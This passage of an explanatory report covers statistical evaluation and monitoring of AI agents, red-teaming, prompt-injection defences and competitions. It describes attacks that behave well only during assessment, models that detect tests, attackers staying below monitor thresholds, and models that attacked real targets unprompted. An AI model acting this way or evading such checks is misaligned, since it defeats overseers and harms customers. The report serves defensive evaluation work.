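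A sound result can also stop applying when the mix of tasks changes. In Huang's telecom data, an expired contract appeared in 32 of 456 runs, or 7%. If the same share held in 3,000 clean runs, only about 210 of them would have tested the contract rule, and the upper limit on the violation rate in those cases would be about 1.4%. If a popular two-year offer then ended and half of all callers had expired contracts, the agent could violate the rule in 0.7% of all runs, seven times the rate the company thought it had excluded, even though it would treat any given customer the same way as before.

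The deployment may change while the company collects more runs. To support an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate, the company needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. At 1,000 runs a day this takes ten months, which is most of the time suppliers usually keep a model version available. Runs from before an update count towards the new version's record only if the company has some other reason to believe the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

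The checker must also find every failure. If it finds only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out a related problem with human review. Its gate counts runs that a person approved, then lets the agent act without review. If the reviewer was catching the bad cases, the clean record partly reflects the reviewer's care, and the agent may do worse alone.

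The gate also resets its count to zero after each rejection, so an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row to pass. An agent that fails 5% of the time reaches this streak after 392 approvals on average. The paper presents this figure as the work needed to collect the evidence. It also means that the rule does not provide 95% confidence, because an agent with the 5% failure rate that the streak was supposed to rule out is certain to pass eventually.

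### A test that allows constant checking

A company watching an agent for deterioration has a similar problem with repeated tries. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if used once. A company that tests each week's runs separately has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if the agent never changes. Pooling the data and retesting after every run does not help. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that doing this with an ordinary test is certain to produce a false alarm eventually.

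A sequential test avoids this. The company chooses a failure rate that it accepts, say 1%, and a worse one that it wants to detect, say 5%. The evidence of deterioration starts at 1. After each run, the company multiplies it by the probability of the result at the 5% rate divided by its probability at the 1% rate. A failure is five times as likely at the worse rate, so it multiplies the evidence by 5. A success is slightly less likely, 0.95 against 0.99, so it multiplies the evidence by about 0.96. After *n* runs with *k* failures, the evidence is

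*E* = 5ᵏ × (0.95 / 0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The alarm sounds when *E* reaches 20. In 40 runs, three failures bring *E* to about 27, two bring it to about 5, and one leaves it back at about 1. Early failures count for more because fewer successes have lowered *E* before them. Two failures in the first seven runs are enough to set off the alarm.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, explain such tests as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it on each run, betting that the agent is worse than the accepted rate. If the agent fails exactly 1% of the time, the average result of each bet is

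0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 / 0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

The gambler neither gains nor loses on average. If the agent fails less often than that, the gambler tends to lose.

The company can stop whenever it likes because, when every bet is fair or unfavourable, no plan for when to quit can raise the gambler's average fortune above 1. If many gamblers bet against a sound agent and more than one in twenty reached 20 and quit, their average fortune would exceed 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks and however long it continues. This result is Ville's inequality. In general, a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α.

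The guarantee holds even if the runs are not independent. Singh's proof assumes only that the chance of failure in the next run, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the accepted rate. If a faulty records update raises that chance above the accepted rate for an afternoon, the assumption fails, but an alarm would then be justified.

The guarantee covers false alarms, not how quickly the test detects a real problem. If the agent fails 5% of the time from the start, the test takes between about 73 and 112 runs on average to raise an alarm. Smaller changes are much harder to detect because the evidence tends to grow only when the true failure rate is above about 2.5%. An agent that fails 2% of the time, twice the accepted rate, may never cause an alarm.

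A long good record also makes the test slow. After 1,000 clean runs, the gambler has almost no money left, and it would take 28 failures in a row to reach 20. One remedy, which Zhou and colleagues use, is to divide the starting money among many possible starting dates. Some money is then left to bet when the agent gets worse, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds because the combined bets are also fair.

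The same method can test assumptions about an agent's surroundings, such as the model from which AgentGuard calculates its probabilities. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of an agent on a windy track. The model predicts that the agent moves in the intended direction 65% to 85% of the time, but a steady wind from one side changes this to 95% in one direction and 55% in the other. A monitor that bets against the model then makes money, and its alarm means that calculations based on the model may no longer hold. In tests across 23 simulated environments, their version of the monitor generally detected such mismatches faster than earlier versions.

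### Telling a changed agent from a changed judge

The telephone company might use a language model as a judge to score conversations for false promises. If the scores fall, the agent may have become worse, or the judge's supplier may have updated the judge. Rolling back an agent that still works well would waste effort, and blaming the judge for a real decline would leave customers receiving more false promises.

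*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of old items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these "anchors" at regular intervals, and a sequential test monitors the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a change in the gap must come from the judge. A second sequential test monitors the scores of new items. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the other test, the system reports that the judge has changed.

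Li tested this on two public datasets, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. For each condition, Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change arriving after the first 300. The experiments included two real changes to the judge. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer and slightly more lenient model, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other, the original judge received stricter instructions. Li compared the sequential test with two older methods on the same anchor scores. The usual rolling test compares recent scores with the baseline after every new score. Page–Hinkley is a classical change detector, and Li set its threshold using 60 extra streams without a change.

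| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the new judge model | Detected the stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling test | 75% of answer streams, 67% of summary streams | 73% and 83% | 73% and 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% | 65% and 100% |
| Sequential test | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% | 97% and 100% |

The rolling test looks fast partly because it raises so many alarms. In 16 of the 60 answer streams, its alarm came before the judge changed. The sequential test took longer, a median of about 500 items after the switch to the new model, but its alarms were far more reliable.

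The method needs enough anchors, and the judge has to rescore them often. The results in the table used 200 anchors, with one rescored after every five items. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the method detected the new judge model in only 7% of streams. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When a simulated judge suddenly became much harsher, the test on new items raised an alarm well before the anchor test did, and the system attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 answer streams. Waiting longer before giving a verdict reduces such errors. With the stricter instructions, 200 anchors and a wait of up to 300 items, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 answer streams and in all 120 summary streams.

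This setup cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. A cheaper version cost 21% but missed most real declines in the product. If the judge and the product change together, the system reports only the change in the judge, so the company has to restore a reliable judge before it can assess the product. The human scores can also become outdated. If the telephone company changed its policy on promises, for example, people would have to relabel the old conversations. Each item in both datasets is a single piece of text, and long agent traces would take people much longer to label.

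### Stopping a run early, and choosing tests as results arrive

A sequential test can also follow the steps of a single run. *E-valuator* is designed for agents paired with a second model, called a verifier, that scores their work after each step. A low score suggests a problem, but an operator cannot tell from the score alone how often acting on it would stop a run that was going to succeed.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a few hundred finished runs whose outcomes are known. It uses some of them to model how the sequence of scores differs between successful and failed runs, and so to estimate the evidence of failure after each step. It then takes other successful runs, records the highest evidence each reached, and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs is likely to exceed it. To set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate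 with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, because the calculation is the same as for 59 clean runs and a 5% failure rate.

*E-valuator* was tested on six sets of mathematics problems and questions with three agents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%. Using the verifier's scores directly stopped 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, early stopping cut the text the model produced by 16% but lowered the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%.

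Losing 31% of successful runs would be unacceptable in most customer service. An operator can choose a lower rate, but the method will then catch fewer failures. The guarantee applies only while new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so an operator who changes the agent or the verifier needs new calibration data.

Zhou and colleagues apply sequential tests to a different problem. An auditor with time to check only 20 or 50 cases has good reason to choose each one based on what the earlier ones revealed. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when cases are chosen this way, and the results can't be used to estimate the average failure rate because the auditor was looking for failures. Zhou and colleagues therefore test two claims. The first is that the system performs acceptably in every group of cases above a minimum size, such as 5% of the total. Strong evidence against this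 claim means the system has failed the audit. The second is that the auditor's search method will eventually find a group in which the system performs badly. Strong evidence against that claim means the system has passed.

An audit can find a failure quickly. In one experiment, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only about 15 to 25 cases to confirm it. The researchers also audited a model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from patients' notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

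A pass is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this kind can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance. Even then, a pass may only mean that the search was weak. In their simulations, auditors who sampled evenly across known groups often passed systems with a real weakness. The company therefore learns little from the number of clean cases unless it also knows how good the auditor is at finding failures.

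### Outcomes that arrive late

All of these methods depend on knowing whether each run succeeded, and sometimes nobody knows for months. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its known outcome the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until a customer notices a charge, and in medicine it can last years.

If outcomes take 60 days to become known, a sequential test on 1 July describes the agent as it was in early May. If the supplier changed the model on 1 June, the test provides no evidence about the new version. The company must not count runs without complaints as successes in the meantime. Each such run would multiply the evidence of deterioration by 0.96, making the test less sensitive while failures accumulated unseen.

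Companies often watch faster signals instead, such as changes in the kinds of requests the agent receives. Solozobov tested this approach on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of these signals detected every change that altered the transactions. It missed changes in which the transactions looked the same but different ones were fraudulent, which no monitoring of inputs alone can detect.

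The contract rule avoids this difficulty because a program can check it against the records within seconds. Where possible, an operator should write bounds that software can check immediately, and send a random sample of the remaining runs to people for early review. The sample will be small, but it covers the current agent, and the operator can calculate how much it shows.

### Why a passed test cannot cover what follows

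The changes to agents and environments discussed so far have been mainly accidental, but Singh considers an attacker who can influence the system both during an assessment and afterwards. The attacker does nothing during the assessment, so the assessor's observations have the same probabilities as in an unattacked system. After the assessor issues a certificate that later results cannot revoke, the attacker begins to interfere. Singh compares this to cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. A model that detects tests could produce a similar pattern without an outside attacker.

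Singh proves that the expected number of extra failures after certification is at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ)

Here *H* is the number of later runs that nobody inspects, *v* is the failure rate while the attacker interferes, and *p* is the failure rate that the system would otherwise have had. The assessor must certify an unattacked system with a probability of at least 1 − γ, so γ is the greatest acceptable chance of refusing a sound one. With 1,000 later runs, failure rates of 30% and 2%, and a 95% chance of certification, the formula gives

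1,000 × (0.30 − 0.02) × 0.95 = 266

The proof is that the assessor cannot distinguish the attacked system from a sound one before issuing the certificate, so both systems receive it equally often. Each later run adds *v* − *p* failures on average.

A stricter test does not help, because any test that a sound system passes 95% of the time will also pass the attacked system 95% of the time. The minimum falls only if the assessor refuses sound systems more often. A stricter test can also require far more trials. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out a failure rate just one percentage point above a reference rate of 45% would take about 22,900 trials on average, when only 40 were available. Even then, the 266 extra failures in the example above would be possible. Issuing the certificate later does not help either if the same number of uninspected runs follows.

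The guarantees of statistical tests cover behaviour during the assessment, so this result does not contradict them. The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the attacker can imitate the unattacked system perfectly, can learn when the certificate has been issued, and still has access afterwards. Removing that access would prevent the attack, as would continued inspection by people who can act on what they find.

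Singh tested whether such attacks are feasible with an agent in a simulated bank. All 48 assessments ended in a certificate. Singh then continued the agent's work from each certificate twice, once with interference and once without, for four tasks each time. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. Counting the one unfinished task as a violation, interference added 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29. Keeping the certificate secret may offer little protection, because in a further experiment the attacking model caused more recorded violations with only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over than with uninformative hints. The difference was no longer clear when Singh made the least favourable assumption about tasks with missing results.

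Continued monitoring changes the result if an alarm permanently withdraws the agent's permission to work. Singh's monitor is a sequential test like the one with rates of 1% and 5%, except that it tests for many possible worse rates at once instead of just one. An attacker could evade a single-rate test by staying just below the level it detects. With an accepted failure rate of 2%, 1,000 runs and a false-alarm chance of 5%, Singh's formula gives a limit of about 106 failures in excess of the accepted rate, however the attacker behaves. An attacker who kept the failure rate at 30% would trigger an alarm within about 22 runs on average, after roughly six excess failures.

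In the simulated bank, Singh's monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current reading. A monitor built around a single worse rate allowed 4.71. Singh's monitor withdrew permission in 45 of the 48 attacked deployments and raised no alarm in 48 deployments without interference. By the formula for clean runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

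With the monitor, the agent carried out only 12.21 tasks per deployment, down from 24.00, and this drop accounts for much of the reduction in violations. If the agent had broken a rule in half of the 12.21 tasks, as it did without a monitor, there would have been about 6.1 violations. There were 3.81, which suggests that the attacker also held back to avoid an alarm.

The monitor also needs correct and timely outcome data. If each result arrives 1,000 runs late, the monitor cannot withdraw permission during the first 1,000 runs, and the company can again expect 266 extra failures. Actions for which even one failure would be too many, such as making large payments or deleting records, still need a gate.

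## Searching for new attacks and updating defences

Failure counts from ordinary conversations measure how often an agent breaks its bounds when nobody is attacking it. But an attacker searches for the rare input that works and can then use it repeatedly. A red team tries to find such inputs first. It looks mostly for jailbreaks, in which the user persuades the model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material, such as an email or a customer record, that the agent reads while working for someone else.

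### One round of attack and repair

Red-teaming starts with a threat model, which is a list of what the company could lose and who might want it. At the telephone company, the assets include the power to restore lines and change bills, the customers' personal records, and the agent's memory of past cases. The attacker might be a customer who wants free service, an outsider who can send text that the agent will read, or an employee with access to the records.

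The team can use two public catalogues to help fill in this list. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, describes failures such as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused permissions and poisoned memory. The team works out what each entry would mean for its own deployment. For example, a customer might poison the agent's memory by planting a false note that the agent relies on in a later conversation. ATLAS, from the research organisation MITRE, catalogues methods that attackers use against AI systems and groups them by the attacker's aim at each stage, from learning about the system to causing damage. The team can use it to turn "poisoned memory" into a scenario with a starting point, a series of steps and a goal.

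The team can also use the catalogues to find gaps in its test plan, by listing its scenarios beside the OWASP entries and looking for entries without a scenario. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes a method for generating varied attacks, notes that a test can overstate an agent's robustness if it omits a class of attack, however persistently it tries the others. Neither catalogue is complete, because both contain only what somebody has already described.

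A scenario should be specific enough to have a definite result. For example, an outsider who can write in one field of a customer's record tries to make the agent restore a line whose contract has ended. The team runs the attack on a copy of the deployment, with invented customers and no connection to the real billing system. If the attack succeeds, the team saves the trace, the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and a record of how the gate and the monitor responded. The team also repeats the attack, perhaps twenty times, to see how often it works.

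The engineers then decide where to intervene. Removing a tool or adding a gate rule stops the forbidden action, whatever text led to it. Filtering incoming text, rewording the instructions or asking the supplier to retrain the model only makes the agent less likely to attempt it.

After the change, the team repeats the successful attack and tries variations, since a defence may block only the original wording. It also reruns older attacks, in case the change has reopened a weakness, and ordinary tasks, in case the agent now refuses them. The team should run another round whenever the model, tools or permissions change, or when it learns of a new kind of attack. The company should also set a maximum interval between rounds, because its supplier may make unannounced changes.

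A round of searching that finds no attacks is a weak reason to stop. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) shows that no general stopping rule can establish that a program is safe from failed attacks alone, however many there are, although a single violation proves it unsafe. The result concerns rules that must work for every program, so engineers may still be able to prove that a particular gate is safe.

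### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, gives a mathematical argument for continually searching for new attacks and updating defences. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) sets out to prove that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST announced the result in June.

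The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most long strings cannot be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. Chaitin showed that, for strings beyond some length, a given proof system cannot prove that any particular string lacks a much shorter program, although nearly all of them do.

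Vassilev applies this to Γ, the set of prompts that a policy deems unacceptable and blocks. Γ is infinite because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words. For a number *n* and a blocked prompt *x*, consider the statement

"Every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*."

Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of it for some *x*. Then somebody could write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof. This program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and some code of fixed length, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. It would output *x*, which contradicts the verified proof that no program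 this short does. So the checker can never accept a proof of the statement for any *x*.

The argument so far is Chaitin's result. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system does not follow from it. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can refuse a prompt without knowing that length. The prompts in question are also in Γ, so the policy blocks them by definition.

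The proof cannot show that every gate can be evaded, because it applies equally well to a gate that refuses every prompt, which nobody can evade. For this gate, Γ contains every possible prompt, and each step of the proof still works. There are infinitely many prompts whose shortest program is longer than *n*, and nobody can prove this of any of them.

The proof would not work if Γ were instead defined as every prompt that the policy prohibits, whether or not the software catches it. The search program has to go through the members of Γ, so the proof would assume a program that can pick out all the prohibited prompts, which the theorem is meant to rule out.

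Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table with the right decision for each one would be a finite and perfect set of guardrails. Nobody could build such a table, and Vassilev notes that no organisation could test every prompt, but these practical obstacles do not depend on Gödel's theorem.

No formal rebuttal seems to have appeared, and some commentators treat the matter as settled, including disesdi, whose security newsletter declared the argument over. Claims of this kind have met some informal doubt. When Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) stated that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in the general case, a reader replied that the supporting paper was about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might keep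 trusted and untrusted text apart.

Vassilev's practical advice is to keep red-teaming, keep updating the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Other theory and experiments support this advice, so the weakness in the proof does not undermine it.

### Filters that judge language and gates that forbid an action

Some impossibility results consider only filters that let innocent prompts through, because a filter could otherwise stop every attack by refusing everything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can both block harmful prompts and let innocent ones through. The proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which can't be opened without a set amount of computation. The model can do that computation but a fast filter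 can't, so the filter can't distinguish the harmful prompt from an innocent one. The result depends on a cryptographic assumption and on a model constructed for the proof, so it rules out a fast filter that works for every model but does not show that filters fail on any particular commercial model.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, in settings where harm is hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The contract rule is an easy case because the gate needs only the line's contract date, which doesn't depend on how the customer words a message.

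*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses an assistant that sends emails and makes payments to distinguish rules that code can enforce exactly from rules that depend on a fallible judge. Ordinary code can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient by adding up the amounts. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved addresses requires a judge to decide whether a text contains personal information, and the judge can be wrong. For any rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked emails that no combination of rules using the same information can improve on. A company can calibrate the judge to guarantee a low miss rate, but sometimes the only way to meet the guarantee is to block every email. The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker can break that assumption by rewording the text.

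Exact rules work best when applied at the moment an agent acts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads an agent's program and decides whether it may run. The paper proves that no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden operation if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A sandbox, an isolated environment, blocks the forbidden operation itself, so nobody has to determine in advance whether the program would perform it.

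Like the filter result, this one concerns the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such obstacles were not typical and came mainly from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, which are the kind a red team would write.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked strong because their developers had tested them only against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 defences. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

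Two of these defences change the prompt. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that revised its own attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Participants in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can fail but not how much computing power an attack would need.

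Later work has reached similar conclusions. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained an attacking model with access only to the defended model's replies, and found leading defences vulnerable in tests on 13 benchmarks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacking agent that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. The only defence that leaked nothing, across 15,000 attacks, used ordinary application code to check the model's replies before the user saw them.

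One kind of defence held where all the others failed, which is better evidence than the count of 15,000 failed attacks. The rule of three cannot turn that count into an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the success rate, because each attack depended on the results of earlier ones and a different attacker might search elsewhere. Code can also look for a secret much more easily than for a false promise to a customer.

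### What the competitions found

Competitions test many models against many attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which red-teamers attacked agents built on 22 models. They made 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 60,000 policy violations. The attacks in a benchmark built from the competition then succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

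*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer competition with 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then concealed it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

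Participants knew exactly which action they had to cause and could see the conversation so far, which real attackers usually cannot. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks. But the rates are averages over contestants of very different ability, so a skilled attacker could do better. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of weaknesses to find.

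After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Of the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A test made from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

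*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concludes that security tests must keep changing as attackers do. The 2025 benchmark shows how quickly tests become outdated. About a year after the competition, *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives an attack success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt against Claude Mythos Preview, and a rate still near zero after 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that a new benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the old one because Claude models had almost saturated it.

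### Automated red teams and updated models

Developers now use models to attack their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches the company's browser agent for weaknesses so that engineers can fix them before criminals find them. OpenAI has since disclosed GPT-Red, a model that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again until it reaches a malicious goal. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI found its earlier models highly vulnerable to GPT-Red and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6.

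TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that after that training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. But GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both the training and the test, so the figure does not show how well Sol resists other attackers. On the new outside benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time and against GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time, according to Schneier on Security. The training apparently did little to protect Sol against the benchmark's attacks, which are placed in material the agent reads.

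OpenAI's own tests of such indirect attacks also rank the three versions of GPT-5.6 differently from the outside benchmark:

| Version of GPT-5.6 | Attack success in OpenAI's indirect tests | Attack success on the outside benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But Luna was the most resistant in one test and the least resistant in the other, so a company choosing between the versions should not rely on either test alone.

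Anthropic's models improved more on the outside benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, and the rate for a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on this benchmark. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar attacks, since Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the competition attacks on its own models. The Decoder reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

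Results also depend on the rest of the deployment. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the older Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that gives its agent a new interface therefore needs to test it against attacks again, even if the model stays the same.

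### Whether a weakness can be patched

Computer security has established ways to find, report and fix weaknesses. In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a company's systems within agreed limits and report findings that others can reproduce. An outside researcher who discovers a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair, often about 90 days, before publishing. The flaw receives an identifier in a public catalogue, the maker releases a patch, and users can check whether their version needs the patch.

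Weaknesses in the conventional software around an agent fit this process. For example, the gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are ordinary functions that inspect a tool call and the current records without using a model. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, because the designers did not want software faults to block legitimate work. An attacker who could cause a crash would therefore get past the gate. Engineers can reproduce this flaw, change the code so that a crash blocks the call, and confirm the repair with a test that gives the same result every time.

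A weakness in the model is harder to identify because it has no known location in the code. The evidence for it is a set of inputs and the share of runs in which each one works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, but not every time. Someone who tried to reproduce a reported attack only once could easily conclude that there was nothing to fix. It is also unclear whether 63 similar attacks across 21 scenarios are one weakness or many. A report should therefore describe the whole family of attacks and give the number of attempts and successes for each deployment tested.

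A company that rents its model cannot repair it. The supplier can retrain the model, but that takes time and may change the agent's behaviour on other tasks. In the meantime, the company can add a gate rule or withdraw a tool.

Retesting an attack after updating a defence can take many runs. Suppose an attack succeeded in half of all runs before a change and fails in all five runs afterwards. If the change had done nothing, five failures in a row would occur only about 3% of the time, so the change has probably helped. But the attack's success rate could still be as high as 45%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs in which the attack always fails, and even those cover only one wording of the attack.

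Disclosure is complicated because attacks transfer between models. Reporting an attack only to the developer of the strongest model may leave users of weaker models exposed, but if the attack is published, criminals can use it against those users. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model.

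A company can therefore measure a weakness in a model, reduce it and test whether it has returned, but it can rarely declare the weakness fixed the way it could with a flaw in ordinary code.

### Making an attack cost more than it earns

For Vassilev, the goal is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend. For a thief, it is enough that the attack loses money. Suppose that finding an attack costs *D* and that the attacker then makes *r* attempts a day for *t* days, until the company blocks it. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, and each success is worth *V*. The attack is profitable if

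*rt*(*qV* − *c*) > *D*

Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to find and works in 2% of attempts, each success brings in $50, and each attempt costs 10 cents. At 1,000 attempts a day, the attacker earns $900 a day and recovers the $20,000 after about 22 days. If the company blocks the attack within a week, the attacker loses more than $13,000. If a gate limits what the agent can give away to $5 per conversation, the attacker never makes a profit.

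The company can therefore make attacks unprofitable without first finding every weakness. A quick response and a low limit on losses also help against attacks the red team missed. Attackers benefit when an attack transfers to other companies' agents, because they can make more attempts for the same initial cost.

The cost of finding an attack is the hardest of these quantities to measure, and competition prizes give only a crude figure. Gray Swan (2025), the company that hosted both competitions, paid $171,800 in the first for about 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 each. The second had a $40,000 prize pool, which came to $4.63 per successful attack. The models and scoring had changed between the two, so the increase does not show that attacks became more expensive. Prize money also leaves out the contestants' time, and an average over thousands of similar attacks understates the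 cost of finding the first successful one.

A better measure would be the cost of finding a new attack on the current deployment. The company could give several independent teams the same budget and record how much each spends on wages and computing before its first success. For a team that finds nothing, the company would record only that the cost exceeds the budget. Repeating the exercise after each update would show whether attacks were becoming more expensive to find. A better attacker might still spend less than the lowest figure recorded.

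Such a figure would also go out of date as attack tools improve. A December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan found that purpose-built AI agents could outperform most human professionals in real penetration tests, at a fraction of the cost. A defence can also be expensive to break without being practically impossible to break. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

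Some attackers are not trying to make money. A government that wants to cut off a hospital's telephones may spend far more than any thief could earn from the attack. The company should not rely on high costs to deter such an attacker, and should not give the agent any tool that can disconnect the hospital.

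## Responding when an agent breaks its bounds

An agent can also break its bounds when nobody is attacking it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each discovered that models in their security tests had attacked real companies or people, although nobody had told them to. In October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that use such agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence", which has been the federal term for AI in general since September 2026.

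### Control incidents and near misses

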